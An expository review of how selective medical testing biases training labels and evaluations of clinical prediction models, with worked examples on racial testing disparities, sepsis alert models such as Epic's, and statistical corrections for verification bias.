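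If the groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics, and those characteristics imply the same risk in both, the theory predicts no gap even when physicians undertest one group. A classifier that uses only x can't distinguish the groups, so a missed case in one lowers the scores of similar patients in both. In the example with recorded rates of 8% and 5%, everyone would get a score of 6.5%. That score is equally too low for both groups, though the undertested patients still miss out on a diagnosis.

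The groups may instead differ in how many high-risk patients they contain, perhaps because one group is older. The theory then predicts no gap if physicians undertest the lower-risk group, but allows one if they undertest the higher-risk group. To see why, suppose some patients have a 20% risk and the rest have a 40% risk. The lower-risk group makes up 60% of the patients at 20% risk and 20% of those at 40% risk, and the higher-risk group makes up the remainder. In the extreme case, physicians test everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

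| True risk | Recorded rate if physicians test only the lower-risk group | Recorded rate if they test only the higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | 8% | 32% |

When physicians skip testing the higher-risk group, they miss most of the diagnoses among the patients at 40% risk, and a classifier trained on the records ranks the two types of patient in the wrong order. When they skip testing the lower-risk group, the recorded rates are still too low, but the classifier ranks the two types correctly.

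The groups may also have the same characteristics but different signs of disease. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which can present differently in women and men, and cite research that found bias in cardiac evaluations of women. In this case, the theory predicts no gap if physicians' decisions in each group follow the signs that matter in that group. Any cases physicians miss will then be the patients with the weakest signs, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

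Test orders may be a misleading training label if physicians look for the wrong signs. Suppose a disease makes women breathless, but physicians test only patients with chest pain. If 30 of 100 sick women also have chest pain, physicians find those 30 and miss the other 70. A classifier trained on these labels learns that breathlessness matters only in women who also have chest pain.

### Simulated patients

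The researchers checked these predictions on simulated patients with ten characteristics each. A patient was sick if a score calculated from the characteristics exceeded a fixed level. Physicians tested everyone above their group's threshold and a random 5% of the others. The researchers trained each classifier on 2,000 patients, evaluated it on 20,000 others whose true disease status they knew, and repeated this 100 times.

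In one experiment, the groups differed only in how many high-risk patients they contained. The table shows the results without undertesting and with the highest threshold for each group.

| Group that physicians undertested | Share of that group wrongly labelled healthy | Gap in AUROC | Cross-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| Lower-risk group | 26.1% | 0.010 | 0.057 |
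| Higher-risk group | 68.3% | 0.050 | 0.166 |

The direction of the difference fits the theory, but the comparison is uneven because physicians missed far more cases in the higher-risk group. At lower thresholds for that group, wrong labels for 14.5% of its patients produced an AUROC gap of 0.008, and wrong labels for 37.7% produced a gap of 0.014. The lower-risk group falls between these results, with 26.1% of patients labeled wrongly and a gap of 0.010. The number of missed cases may therefore explain most of the difference. Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the higher-risk group has more sick patients to miss.

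When the higher-risk group was severely undertested, the ranking was still more accurate in that group (AUROC 0.900) than in the lower-risk group (AUROC 0.850), even though physicians had found every case in the lower-risk group.

The gaps also depend on limited data. In this simulation, patients' characteristics fully determine whether they are sick, physicians test at least 5% of every kind of sick patient, and no healthy patient has a positive label. With unlimited data, a perfect classifier would still rank every sick patient above every healthy one. Real hospitals also have limited data, but they treat diseases that no record fully predicts, so the simulated gaps are a poor guide to the size of real ones.

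Another experiment changed how the characteristics related to disease in one group. With the highest testing threshold, that group's AUROC was 0.834 when the relation was the same in both groups and 0.710 when it differed most. The fully tested group's AUROC stayed at 0.977.

The figure of 0.834 is surprising because the groups were alike at that point, where the theory predicts no gap. The gap probably arose because this classifier could tell the groups apart. If it could not, the wrong labels in one group would also have affected the scores in the other. Knowing a patient's group can therefore make the gap worse, because the classifier can learn that group's missing diagnoses separately. Mhasawade and colleagues argue more generally that when proxy labels are biased, fitting a separate model to each group can introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome, even though each model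 predicts the proxy better.

### Testing rates in Boston and Michigan

Chang and colleagues then looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that many developers use for training. They compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients received seven of nine common tests at significantly lower rates. Rates of the other two, troponin and D-dimer, did not differ significantly.

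The researchers caution that these results do not prove undertesting, because the patients may have differed in how ill they were. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce that problem in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, using emergency visits at the same Boston hospital and at Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. White patients there were about nine years older at the median, which alone could lead to more testing. The researchers therefore matched each Black patient's visit, where possible, to a White patient's visit by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5.

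| Test | White, all Boston admissions | Black, all Boston admissions | White minus Black, matched visits in Boston | White minus Black, matched visits in Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 8.7% | 8.6% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

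Among emergency visits in Boston, matching patients on age, sex, complaint and urgency reduced the racial gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so differences in these factors accounted for about four-fifths of the gap. The gap reversed for troponin, which physicians ordered more often for Black patients. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the results were similar at two hospitals.

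Matching on four facts doesn't guarantee equal risk, since the researchers left out other illnesses and medical history. The matched patients also don't represent all patients. In Boston, the matched sample included 51.0% of Black patients' visits and 19.3% of White patients' visits. The results were similar when the researchers matched without the triage score, which could itself be biased.

Hospital admission explained part of the remaining gap, because inpatients have more tests, and physicians in Boston admitted 37.7% of the matched White patients and 35.0% of the matched Black patients. But the decision to admit may also be biased, so comparing only admitted patients could hide unequal treatment.

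Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the differences reflect too few tests in one group or too many in the other. The distinction matters less for a label. In the matched Boston visits, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture. If cultures were equally likely to find an infection in both groups, counting untested patients as negative would result in about 8% fewer recorded infections among Black patients. Removing race from the inputs would not reliably prevent a classifier from learning this difference, because other recorded information correlates with race.

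### Skeletal surveys for suspected child abuse

A test order can also reflect suspicion of a person. A skeletal survey is a series of X-rays of a young child's whole body. Physicians order it mainly to look for hidden fractures when they think someone may have hurt the child.

*Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* summarises several US studies of race and suspected abuse. Wood and colleagues studied children with traumatic brain injuries at 39 hospitals and found that 84% of Black infants and 67.8% of White infants had a skeletal survey. Lane and colleagues found that Black and Latino children with fractures were about eight times as likely as White children to have a skeletal survey, regardless of insurance or the likelihood that abuse caused the injury.

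Wood and colleagues' figures may partly reflect differences in risk. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pediatricians May Apply Bias in Abuse Assessment, Study Finds* (2010), the researchers could not examine each child's records to determine how likely abuse was. Hymel and colleagues came closer to comparing children at equal risk. They found that among children in intensive care with head injuries at 18 sites, physicians were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients as White patients. The difference was largest among patients with a low estimated risk of abuse. A lower ordering threshold for minority patients would produce this pattern, because physicians investigate nearly everyone when the signs of abuse are strong.

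The evidence on Hispanic children conflicts. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed national data representing 634,309 children admitted after an injury. After adjustment for socioeconomic factors and hospital characteristics, Black children were more likely than others to be suspected victims of abuse, and Hispanic children were less likely.

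Suppose a developer used skeletal surveys as the label for suspected abuse, and the rates of 84% for Black infants and 67.8% for White infants held among those with identical injuries. A classifier that could infer race would give the Black infants a score of 0.84 and the White infants a score of about 0.68. If a hospital then investigated every family with a score above 0.75, it would investigate all the Black families and none of the White ones, turning a 16-point gap in testing into a 100-point gap in investigations.

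Training on the fractures that surveys find would not solve the problem if untested children counted as negative. One comparison of surveyed children found no difference by race in the rate of rib fractures, which often indicate abuse. If surveys found fractures equally often regardless of race, the survey rates above would still produce records with 24% more fractures per Black infant, only because physicians ordered surveys for Black infants more often.

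### Drug tests at childbirth

A drug test at childbirth reflects suspicion of the patient herself. A positive result can lead to a child welfare investigation and family separation, as Ganetsky, Yates and colleagues (2024) note in *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing*.

Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients*, studied 37,860 patients who gave birth in a large Pennsylvania health system. Staff asked every patient about substance use. The system's policy required a urine test for patients whose answers indicated use, who had a history of use in the past year, who had few prenatal visits, or who had certain unexplained complications. The adjusted figures in the table account for differences in factors such as age, tobacco use and the number of prenatal visits.

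| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history of substance use | 21% | 9% |
| Tested at delivery | 25% | 10% |
| Tests that were positive | 40% | 52% |
| Positive tests per 100 patients, tested or not | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Tested, no recorded history (adjusted) | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Tested, recorded history (adjusted) | 76.4% | 68.7% |
| Positive, recorded history (adjusted) | 58.3% | 66.7% |

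The choice of label determines which group looks riskier. A classifier trained on test orders would give Black patients higher scores on average, as would one trained on test results with untested patients counted as negative. A classifier trained only on tested patients' results would give White patients higher scores.

Some of the difference in testing follows from the policy, because more Black patients had a recorded history of substance use. Physicians would have tested about 18% of Black patients if they had tested them at the adjusted rates for White patients with the same history. This suggests that recorded history accounts for roughly half of the gap between 10% and 25%.

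But a recorded history may come from unequal testing during pregnancy. Ganetsky and colleagues studied 6,240 births at a New Jersey medical centre that had no formal policy on such tests. Physicians tested 53% of Black patients and 22% of White patients during pregnancy. After adjustment, Black patients had 2.09 times the odds of being tested but about the same odds of a positive result (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.25). The researchers found no racial difference among patients tested only at delivery, but that group had only 167 patients.

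The researchers' model also allowed the effect of race to vary with insurance, and its estimates imply that the odds were only about 1.2 times as high, rather than 2.09 times, for Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Inner-city prenatal practices tested 68% of their patients and the other practices tested 15%, so many orders may reflect a clinic's routine rather than suspicion of a particular patient.

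Earlier tests can also lead to later ones. *Incidence of Newborn Drug Testing and Variations by Birthing Parent Race* reports that the odds of a drug test were 2.72 times as high for newborns of Black parents as for those of White parents, and 1.31 times as high after adjustment. The adjustment included whether the parent had a drug test during pregnancy. Even when that test found no illicit substance, the newborn's odds of a test were 3.49 times as high as when the parent had no test. If physicians order prenatal tests unequally, the adjusted figure understates the inequality.

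A hospital can try to make the decision to test less dependent on individual suspicion. Naqvi, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Oral Concurrent Session 4*, describe a medical centre that introduced a tablet questionnaire in 2023, with a fixed algorithm that turns the answers into test orders. A classifier trained on records from before and after such a change would treat orders based on a clinician's suspicion and orders based on questionnaire answers as the same label.

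### Why yields can mislead

Jarlenski and colleagues found that physicians tested Black patients more often and that those tests were less often positive. The yield, or share of tests that are positive, is an average over everyone tested, while a threshold concerns only the patients whom a physician was barely willing to test. The lower yield therefore does not establish that physicians used a lower threshold for Black patients, nor would equal yields establish that the thresholds were equal.

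Suppose two groups contain patients with risks of 5%, 20% and 50%, and group B has more patients at the highest risk.

| Group and ordering threshold | Tested at 5% risk | Tested at 20% risk | Tested at 50% risk | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 10% | 0 | 100 | 50 | 30% |
| B, threshold 10% | 0 | 50 | 150 | 42.5% |
| B, threshold 5% | 100 | 50 | 150 | 30% |

When physicians use the same 10% risk threshold for both groups, the yield is lower in A, and an observer might wrongly conclude that they test A too readily. If they lower the threshold for B to 5%, the yields are equal, so comparing yields does not reveal that physicians test B more readily than A.

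Statisticians call this infra-marginality. To check whether physicians undertest a high-risk group, Chang and colleagues (2022) suggest threshold tests, statistical methods that estimate each group's testing threshold instead of comparing average yields. Abaluck and colleagues studied the results of scans that physicians only just decided to order, with the same aim.

The mix of patients could have affected the yield of the drug tests. Opioids accounted for 40% of recorded substance use among White patients and about 8% among Black patients, whose histories mostly involved cannabis. Jarlenski and colleagues counted a test as positive if it detected any of several drugs, including methadone and buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. A patient taking either as prescribed would almost always test positive, so White patients in treatment could raise their group's yield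 even if physicians applied the same threshold to everyone.

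## Test orders as the moment at which a disease was suspected

A test order records what a physician ordered and when, and researchers often take that time as the moment she first suspected a disease. Yang and colleagues call such an event a recognition proxy. Researchers can use it to ask whether a program would have flagged the disease before the physician did.

Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while reacting to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A warning is therefore most useful if it arrives before anyone suspects sepsis.

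### How Sepsis-3 dates an infection

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to the records. A common choice is Sepsis-3, which an international group of specialists published in 2016. It requires a suspected infection together with signs of failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it in this form:

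- Suspected infection: a physician orders a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient receives at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
- Organ dysfunction: the patient's SOFA score, which grades how badly organs such as the lungs and kidneys are failing, changes by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

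Other descriptions of the 2016 rule reverse the antibiotic window, allowing the first dose up to 24 hours before the culture or up to 72 hours after it. The two versions differ only for patients whose culture and first dose were more than a day apart.

The culture counts whether or not it grows any bacteria. The recorded start of sepsis therefore depends on when a physician decided to act.

Suppose a woman is in hospital with pneumonia, and her SOFA score rises by two points at 10:00. Dutta and colleagues date the onset of sepsis from the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) dates it from when the last of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ dysfunction occurs. The last column shows how each team would count an alarm that a program raised at noon.

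| Physician's action | Onset by earliest order | Onset once all criteria are met | Alarm at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture at 08:00, antibiotics at 09:00 | 08:00 | 10:00 | Too late |
| Culture at 14:00, antibiotics at 15:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 2 or 3 hours early |
| Culture at 20:00, antibiotics at 21:00 | 20:00 | 21:00 | 8 or 9 hours early |
| Antibiotics at 15:00, no culture | None | None | False alarm |
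| Neither | None | None | False alarm |

The organ dysfunction begins at the same time in every row, but the program seems to give more warning when the physician orders tests later. A hospital whose staff recognise sepsis late can therefore make a program look better.

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as negative if nobody orders a culture, however ill she becomes. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis left out sepsis in patients whom staff never cultured and treated. An alarm for such a patient could be very useful, but the evaluation would count it as a false alarm.

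### The early Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems' record-keeping software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The company released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model scored each hospital patient every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted a patient as a case if she met either of two US government definitions, rather than Sepsis-3. One of the two requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction but does not require a culture.

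For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off time and measured how well it separated patients with sepsis from the others. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps show how severe an illness is. The table also shows what would have happened at the score that triggered alerts in the hospital.

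| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of cases, physicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so they had usually begun to act by then. Of the patients the model flagged before those orders, only 5% had sepsis, about the same as the share among all patients, so its flags were no use for finding cases.

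Using only scores from before the blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while using only scores from before the fluid order lowered it to 0.61. According to the University of Michigan, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had already raised the same concern about models that use records of care.

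The orders are imperfect signs of suspicion, though. Order sets produced 38% of the lactate orders, and a US quality measure encourages hospitals to treat possible sepsis early. Some cut-offs may therefore fall before anyone had seriously considered sepsis, which would make the evaluation harder than intended.

The AUROC could also have fallen below 0.5 because patients without sepsis had more time to receive at least one high score, rather than because high scores pointed to healthier patients. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, and most had an order before that. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and the researchers appear to have used these patients' scores from the whole stay.

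### Less suspicion or less data

An earlier cut-off removes the traces of a physician's suspicion, but it also leaves less data of every kind, which might make any model perform worse. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this by dividing the patients with sepsis into five groups according to how many orders they had at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model's predictions were less accurate before treatment began than before the patient met the sepsis criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

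The researchers also built a simpler model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off to the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

They conclude that both explanations probably contribute. Their comparison suggests that the shortage of data may be the larger one, because the model without orders lost 0.09, three-fifths of the 0.15 that the Epic model lost. This is only a rough guide, because the two models differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues also point out that suspicion can prompt staff to take more physiological measurements. The model without orders could therefore have picked up some suspicion too.

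### The updated model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and moved the cut-off time to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if one came before onset.

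| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median warning before the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 with the original cut-off and from 0.80 to 0.90 with the earlier one. This small drop is weak evidence about what the model relies on, because moving the cut-off only slightly removes few scores. The two cut-offs tend to be close together because Sepsis-3 itself requires a culture and antibiotics. At three of the four sites, the median warning shortened by an hour or less.

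More importantly, the AUROC was still at least 0.80 before any of these orders, compared with 0.47 for the original model in Michigan. They differ partly because Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. Many of these people went home within hours and were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues tested the new version elsewhere, its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

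The new model is still clearly better than the old one. When Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, the old model's AUROC before the onset of sepsis was only 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site, and it also did better before the first order.

The exclusions favoured the new model. It can't produce reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. Physicians had acted on these patients' infections before the model could give a usable score. To find out how often the model would beat its physicians, a hospital would have to count these cases against the model.

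Staff could also see the alerts. If an alert at noon led a physician to order a culture at 12:30, the alert counted as a correct prediction of a case it had helped to create. Wong and colleagues recognise that this could have inflated the results. They consider a large effect unlikely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

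### Tests with hidden scores

Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from staff during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US. Restricting the analysis to scores from before the culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. The restriction was very unlikely to lower it, because the researchers had dated the onset of sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic.

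Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the model's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but its alerts became more precise. This suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, perhaps because the analysis kept only those who had a lactate test. In that group, patients with sepsis would also be harder to tell apart from those without it, so the lower AUROC is weak evidence that the model relied on physicians' suspicion.

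The definition of sepsis affected the results too. Under Sepsis-3, these encounters included 5,832 cases, and the model's AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on inflammation and organ dysfunction, there were 2,366 cases and the AUROC was 0.94. Under one that requires a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction, there were 3,881 cases and the AUROC was 0.85.

Tuttle and colleagues also tested the new version, with its scores hidden, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. When they used one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they compared patients hour by hour, using recent scores to predict sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

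Short stays partly explain the higher figure. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Such patients stayed much longer in Kamran and colleagues' study, so the same method probably made the model look worse there.

Other evaluations that considered each score separately had better results. Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both teams used versions adjusted to local patients, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Evaluators of early warning therefore have to specify which scores they compare as well as when they stop counting them.

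### When nobody suspects sepsis

A model that relies on test results may fail when a physician hasn't thought of sepsis, because nobody has ordered the tests it needs. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) call this an "awareness deadlock". A physician who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no lactate test, the model gives a low score because there is no abnormal result, and the low score reassures the physician.

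Prasad and colleagues give the example of a published sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999. Prasad and colleagues describe this as an impossibly reassuring lactate result, because high lactate is a warning sign. A model could learn to treat −9,999 only as a sign that nobody ran the test, but in most hospital records the absence of a test is itself associated with health.

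In their own data, missing lactate tests were strongly associated with not having sepsis. About half the patients in the training sample had sepsis, and 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. As a result, about 2% of untested patients had sepsis, compared with about two-thirds of tested patients. A model could therefore learn a great deal about who had sepsis from whether the lactate value was missing, without using the lactate level itself.

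Prasad and colleagues argue that the deadlock is a risk but did not measure how often it happens. They instead built models that use information available for nearly every patient on arrival. One used age, sex and vital signs, and had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 at four hospitals. Another also used the presence of a major long-term illness and the answers to three questions:

- Was the patient tired or confused?
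- Had anyone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
- Did the patient have both a localised symptom, such as flank pain, and a general sign of infection, such as fever?

This model reached 0.78 to 0.83, although chart reviewers answered the questions rather than busy triage staff.

Both models work before the hospital has ordered any tests, but the larger one still uses suspicion raised before arrival, which may come from the referring doctor. The labels also depend on hospital orders, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspected a patient's sepsis, she would count as not having it, and a low score for her would count as correct.

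### A score for patients already under suspicion

Developers can avoid part of this problem by building a model only for patients in whom a physician already suspects an infection. One example is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2024 as the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues enrolled only adults for whom a clinician had ordered a blood culture.

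The score combines up to 22 facts, such as age, vital signs and blood test results, to estimate the chance that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. If one of several essential measurements is missing, the software gives no score, so missing measurements of this kind can't be mistaken for normal ones. It estimates some other missing values, including lactate.

The researchers tested the score on 698 patients at hospitals that had not contributed training data. Clinicians who read the full charts judged that 21.6% of these patients had sepsis, and the score's AUROC was 0.81. A low score divided the odds of sepsis by ten, which would reduce a patient's chance of sepsis from 21.6% to about 3%. A very high score multiplied the odds by 8.3, which would raise the chance from 21.6% to about 70%.

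The study included only patients with a blood culture order, and clinicians reviewed their cases to decide who counted as ill. This works well as long as hospitals use the score only on patients with such an order. The study provides no evidence about patients without one, so it can't show that a low score is reassuring for them or that the software would make a physician suspect sepsis sooner. A later comparison with other tests, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026), also covered patients already suspected of infection, 6,027 in all.

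### Why the test must be specific

A blood culture order suggests that a physician suspected an infection, but not necessarily sepsis. When Chen and colleagues evaluated RaDaR, their rare-disease model, they counted an order as suspicion only if it was for a highly specific test, such as the antibody test for cat-scratch disease.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with swollen glands and suspects cat-scratch disease in five. She orders the antibody test for four of those five and for one of the other 95. She orders a blood count for all five and for 60 of the others. She therefore suspected the disease in four of the five patients with an antibody order, but in only five of the 65 with a blood count order, or one in 13.

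How specific a test is also affects the date assigned to the suspicion. Doctors often order a blood count at the first visit for vague symptoms, so treating that order as the moment of suspicion would set the date too early and make a model look slow. An antibody test can set the date too late if the doctor first spends weeks ruling out more common explanations.

Sepsis-3 makes the blood culture a more specific sign of suspicion by also requiring antibiotics. A doctor who orders a culture only to follow the ward's protocol will often not start antibiotics. But the rule misses cases in which a doctor suspects an infection and waits for the culture result before treating it.

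Chen and colleagues' patients made an average of 4.46 visits over 5.78 months at the study hospitals before anyone suspected the right disease. RaDaR suggested it an average of 1.87 months earlier (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.21). One patient had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and earlier genetic tests had found nothing. RaDaR suggested the disease at the first visit, three visits before the physicians considered it.

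All of these patients had a rare disease that physicians eventually diagnosed. The records therefore can't show how often RaDaR would suggest a rare disease for someone without one, or whether it would find patients whom physicians never diagnose. RaDaR could also list several diseases at every visit, while a physician received credit only for writing the disease down or ordering a specific test.

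Chen and colleagues' randomised trial used written cases that stopped before the decisive test or the diagnosis, so it did not need a date of suspicion. Physicians with RaDaR were right in 49.4% of cases, compared with 28.0% for those with internet search alone. This is good evidence that RaDaR can bring a rare disease to a physician's attention, but the trial did not measure how much sooner that would happen in a clinic.

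### Checking claims of early recognition

Yang and colleagues propose different evidence for each of two claims that developers might make. The weaker is that a model predicts a future outcome before physicians recognise the problem. To support it, researchers should choose in advance an event to mark when physicians recognised the problem, use only predictions made before that event, and repeat the analysis with earlier and later events. They should also decide in advance how to handle routine orders and patients with no such event.

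The choice of proxy can shift the apparent time of recognition by days. Standard definitions of some complications after pancreatic or liver surgery refer to fixed days after the operation, so the recorded diagnosis may come long after a surgeon first became worried. Kamran and colleagues and Wong and colleagues compared several kinds of order, but all of these orders show when a clinician acted rather than when she first became concerned.

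To support the stronger claim that a model detects a change in the patient's condition before physicians do, Yang and colleagues want an independent judgment of when the change became recognisable. Reviewers would see only what was in the record at a given time, such as the drainage and laboratory results available by 06:00 on the third day after pancreatic surgery. They would not see the later treatment, the outcome or the model's scores. The sample would include patients who did and did not later have complications, so that reviewers could not assume that a complication was coming.

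Suppose reviewers judge a patient's record as it stood at 06:00 and again at 12:00. They see normal recovery at 06:00 and a clear problem at 12:00, so the problem became recognisable between those times. The physician orders a blood culture at 20:00.

| Model's first alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | Predicted the problem before the record showed it |
| 09:00 | Can't tell whether the record already showed it |
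| 15:00 | Recognised the problem five hours before the culture order |
| 21:00 | Came after the physician had acted |

The physician's delay was between 8 and 14 hours. But if a nurse had written "possible sepsis" at 14:00, the 15:00 alert would have come an hour after the first recorded suspicion. Repeating the analysis with the note as the proxy for suspicion would show this.

To limit hindsight, the reviewers could write down each judgment before seeing the next part of the record, or different reviewers could judge different points in time. A problem that later resolved by itself would still count, because the reviewers would be judging what the evidence showed at the time.

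A program that raised an alarm for every patient on admission would alert earlier than every physician. Yang and colleagues therefore also want researchers to compare the model's scores with the reviewers' judgments for all the patients, including those who never had a problem, and to report how many false alerts the model raises over a given period.

They present this as a framework and do not apply it to data. The evaluations of the Epic model address only the weaker claim, because none included a blinded review of what was recognisable at each time.

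Even careful reviewers have only the record, which may contain extra blood pressure readings because a nurse was already alarmed. Yang and colleagues accept that researchers can show only that a model's prediction came before the chosen proxy, not that it came before the clinician first became aware of the problem.

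## Methods of correcting for who was tested

To correct for selective testing, researchers need either new data or an assumption about how physicians chose whom to test. The oldest corrections assume that physicians relied only on recorded information.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias assumes that among patients with the same test result, those who got the reference standard are as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. Researchers can then apply the disease rate among verified patients to everyone with that result.

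*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Physicians strongly recommend a biopsy after an abnormal scan, and a few people with normal scans also have a biopsy.

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
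| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. For the correction, let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of people with abnormal and normal scans, and p₊ and p₋ the shares of biopsies that found cancer in each group. The corrected sensitivity is

n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋) = 66.7 / (66.7 + 50) = 57%

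The same reasoning gives a corrected specificity of 91%. The scan therefore misses many more cancers, and produces far fewer false positives, than the results from biopsied patients alone suggested. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension for studies in which the results of three screening tests influence who gets the reference standard.

The correction is unreliable when few people with normal results get the reference standard. In the example, one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each cancer found among them counts as ten. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if biopsies had found two such cancers and 87% if they had found one, a difference of ten points from a single patient out of 500.

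Corrected estimates can be imprecise even in large studies. In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom received the reference standard test, the true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of PSA tests in 6,691 men reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60. One additional cancer in a man with a very low PSA would have reduced it to about 0.78.

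### Weighting by the chance of a label

Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to any amount of recorded information. Each labelled patient counts as 1/π patients, where π is the chance that a patient like him gets a label. In the scan example, π is 0.75 after an abnormal scan and 0.1 after a normal one, so the biopsied patients count as 1.33 and 10 people, which reproduces the Begg–Greenes result. To evaluate a classifier, a developer would estimate π for each tested patient from the record and calculate

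weighted accuracy = Σ(mᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

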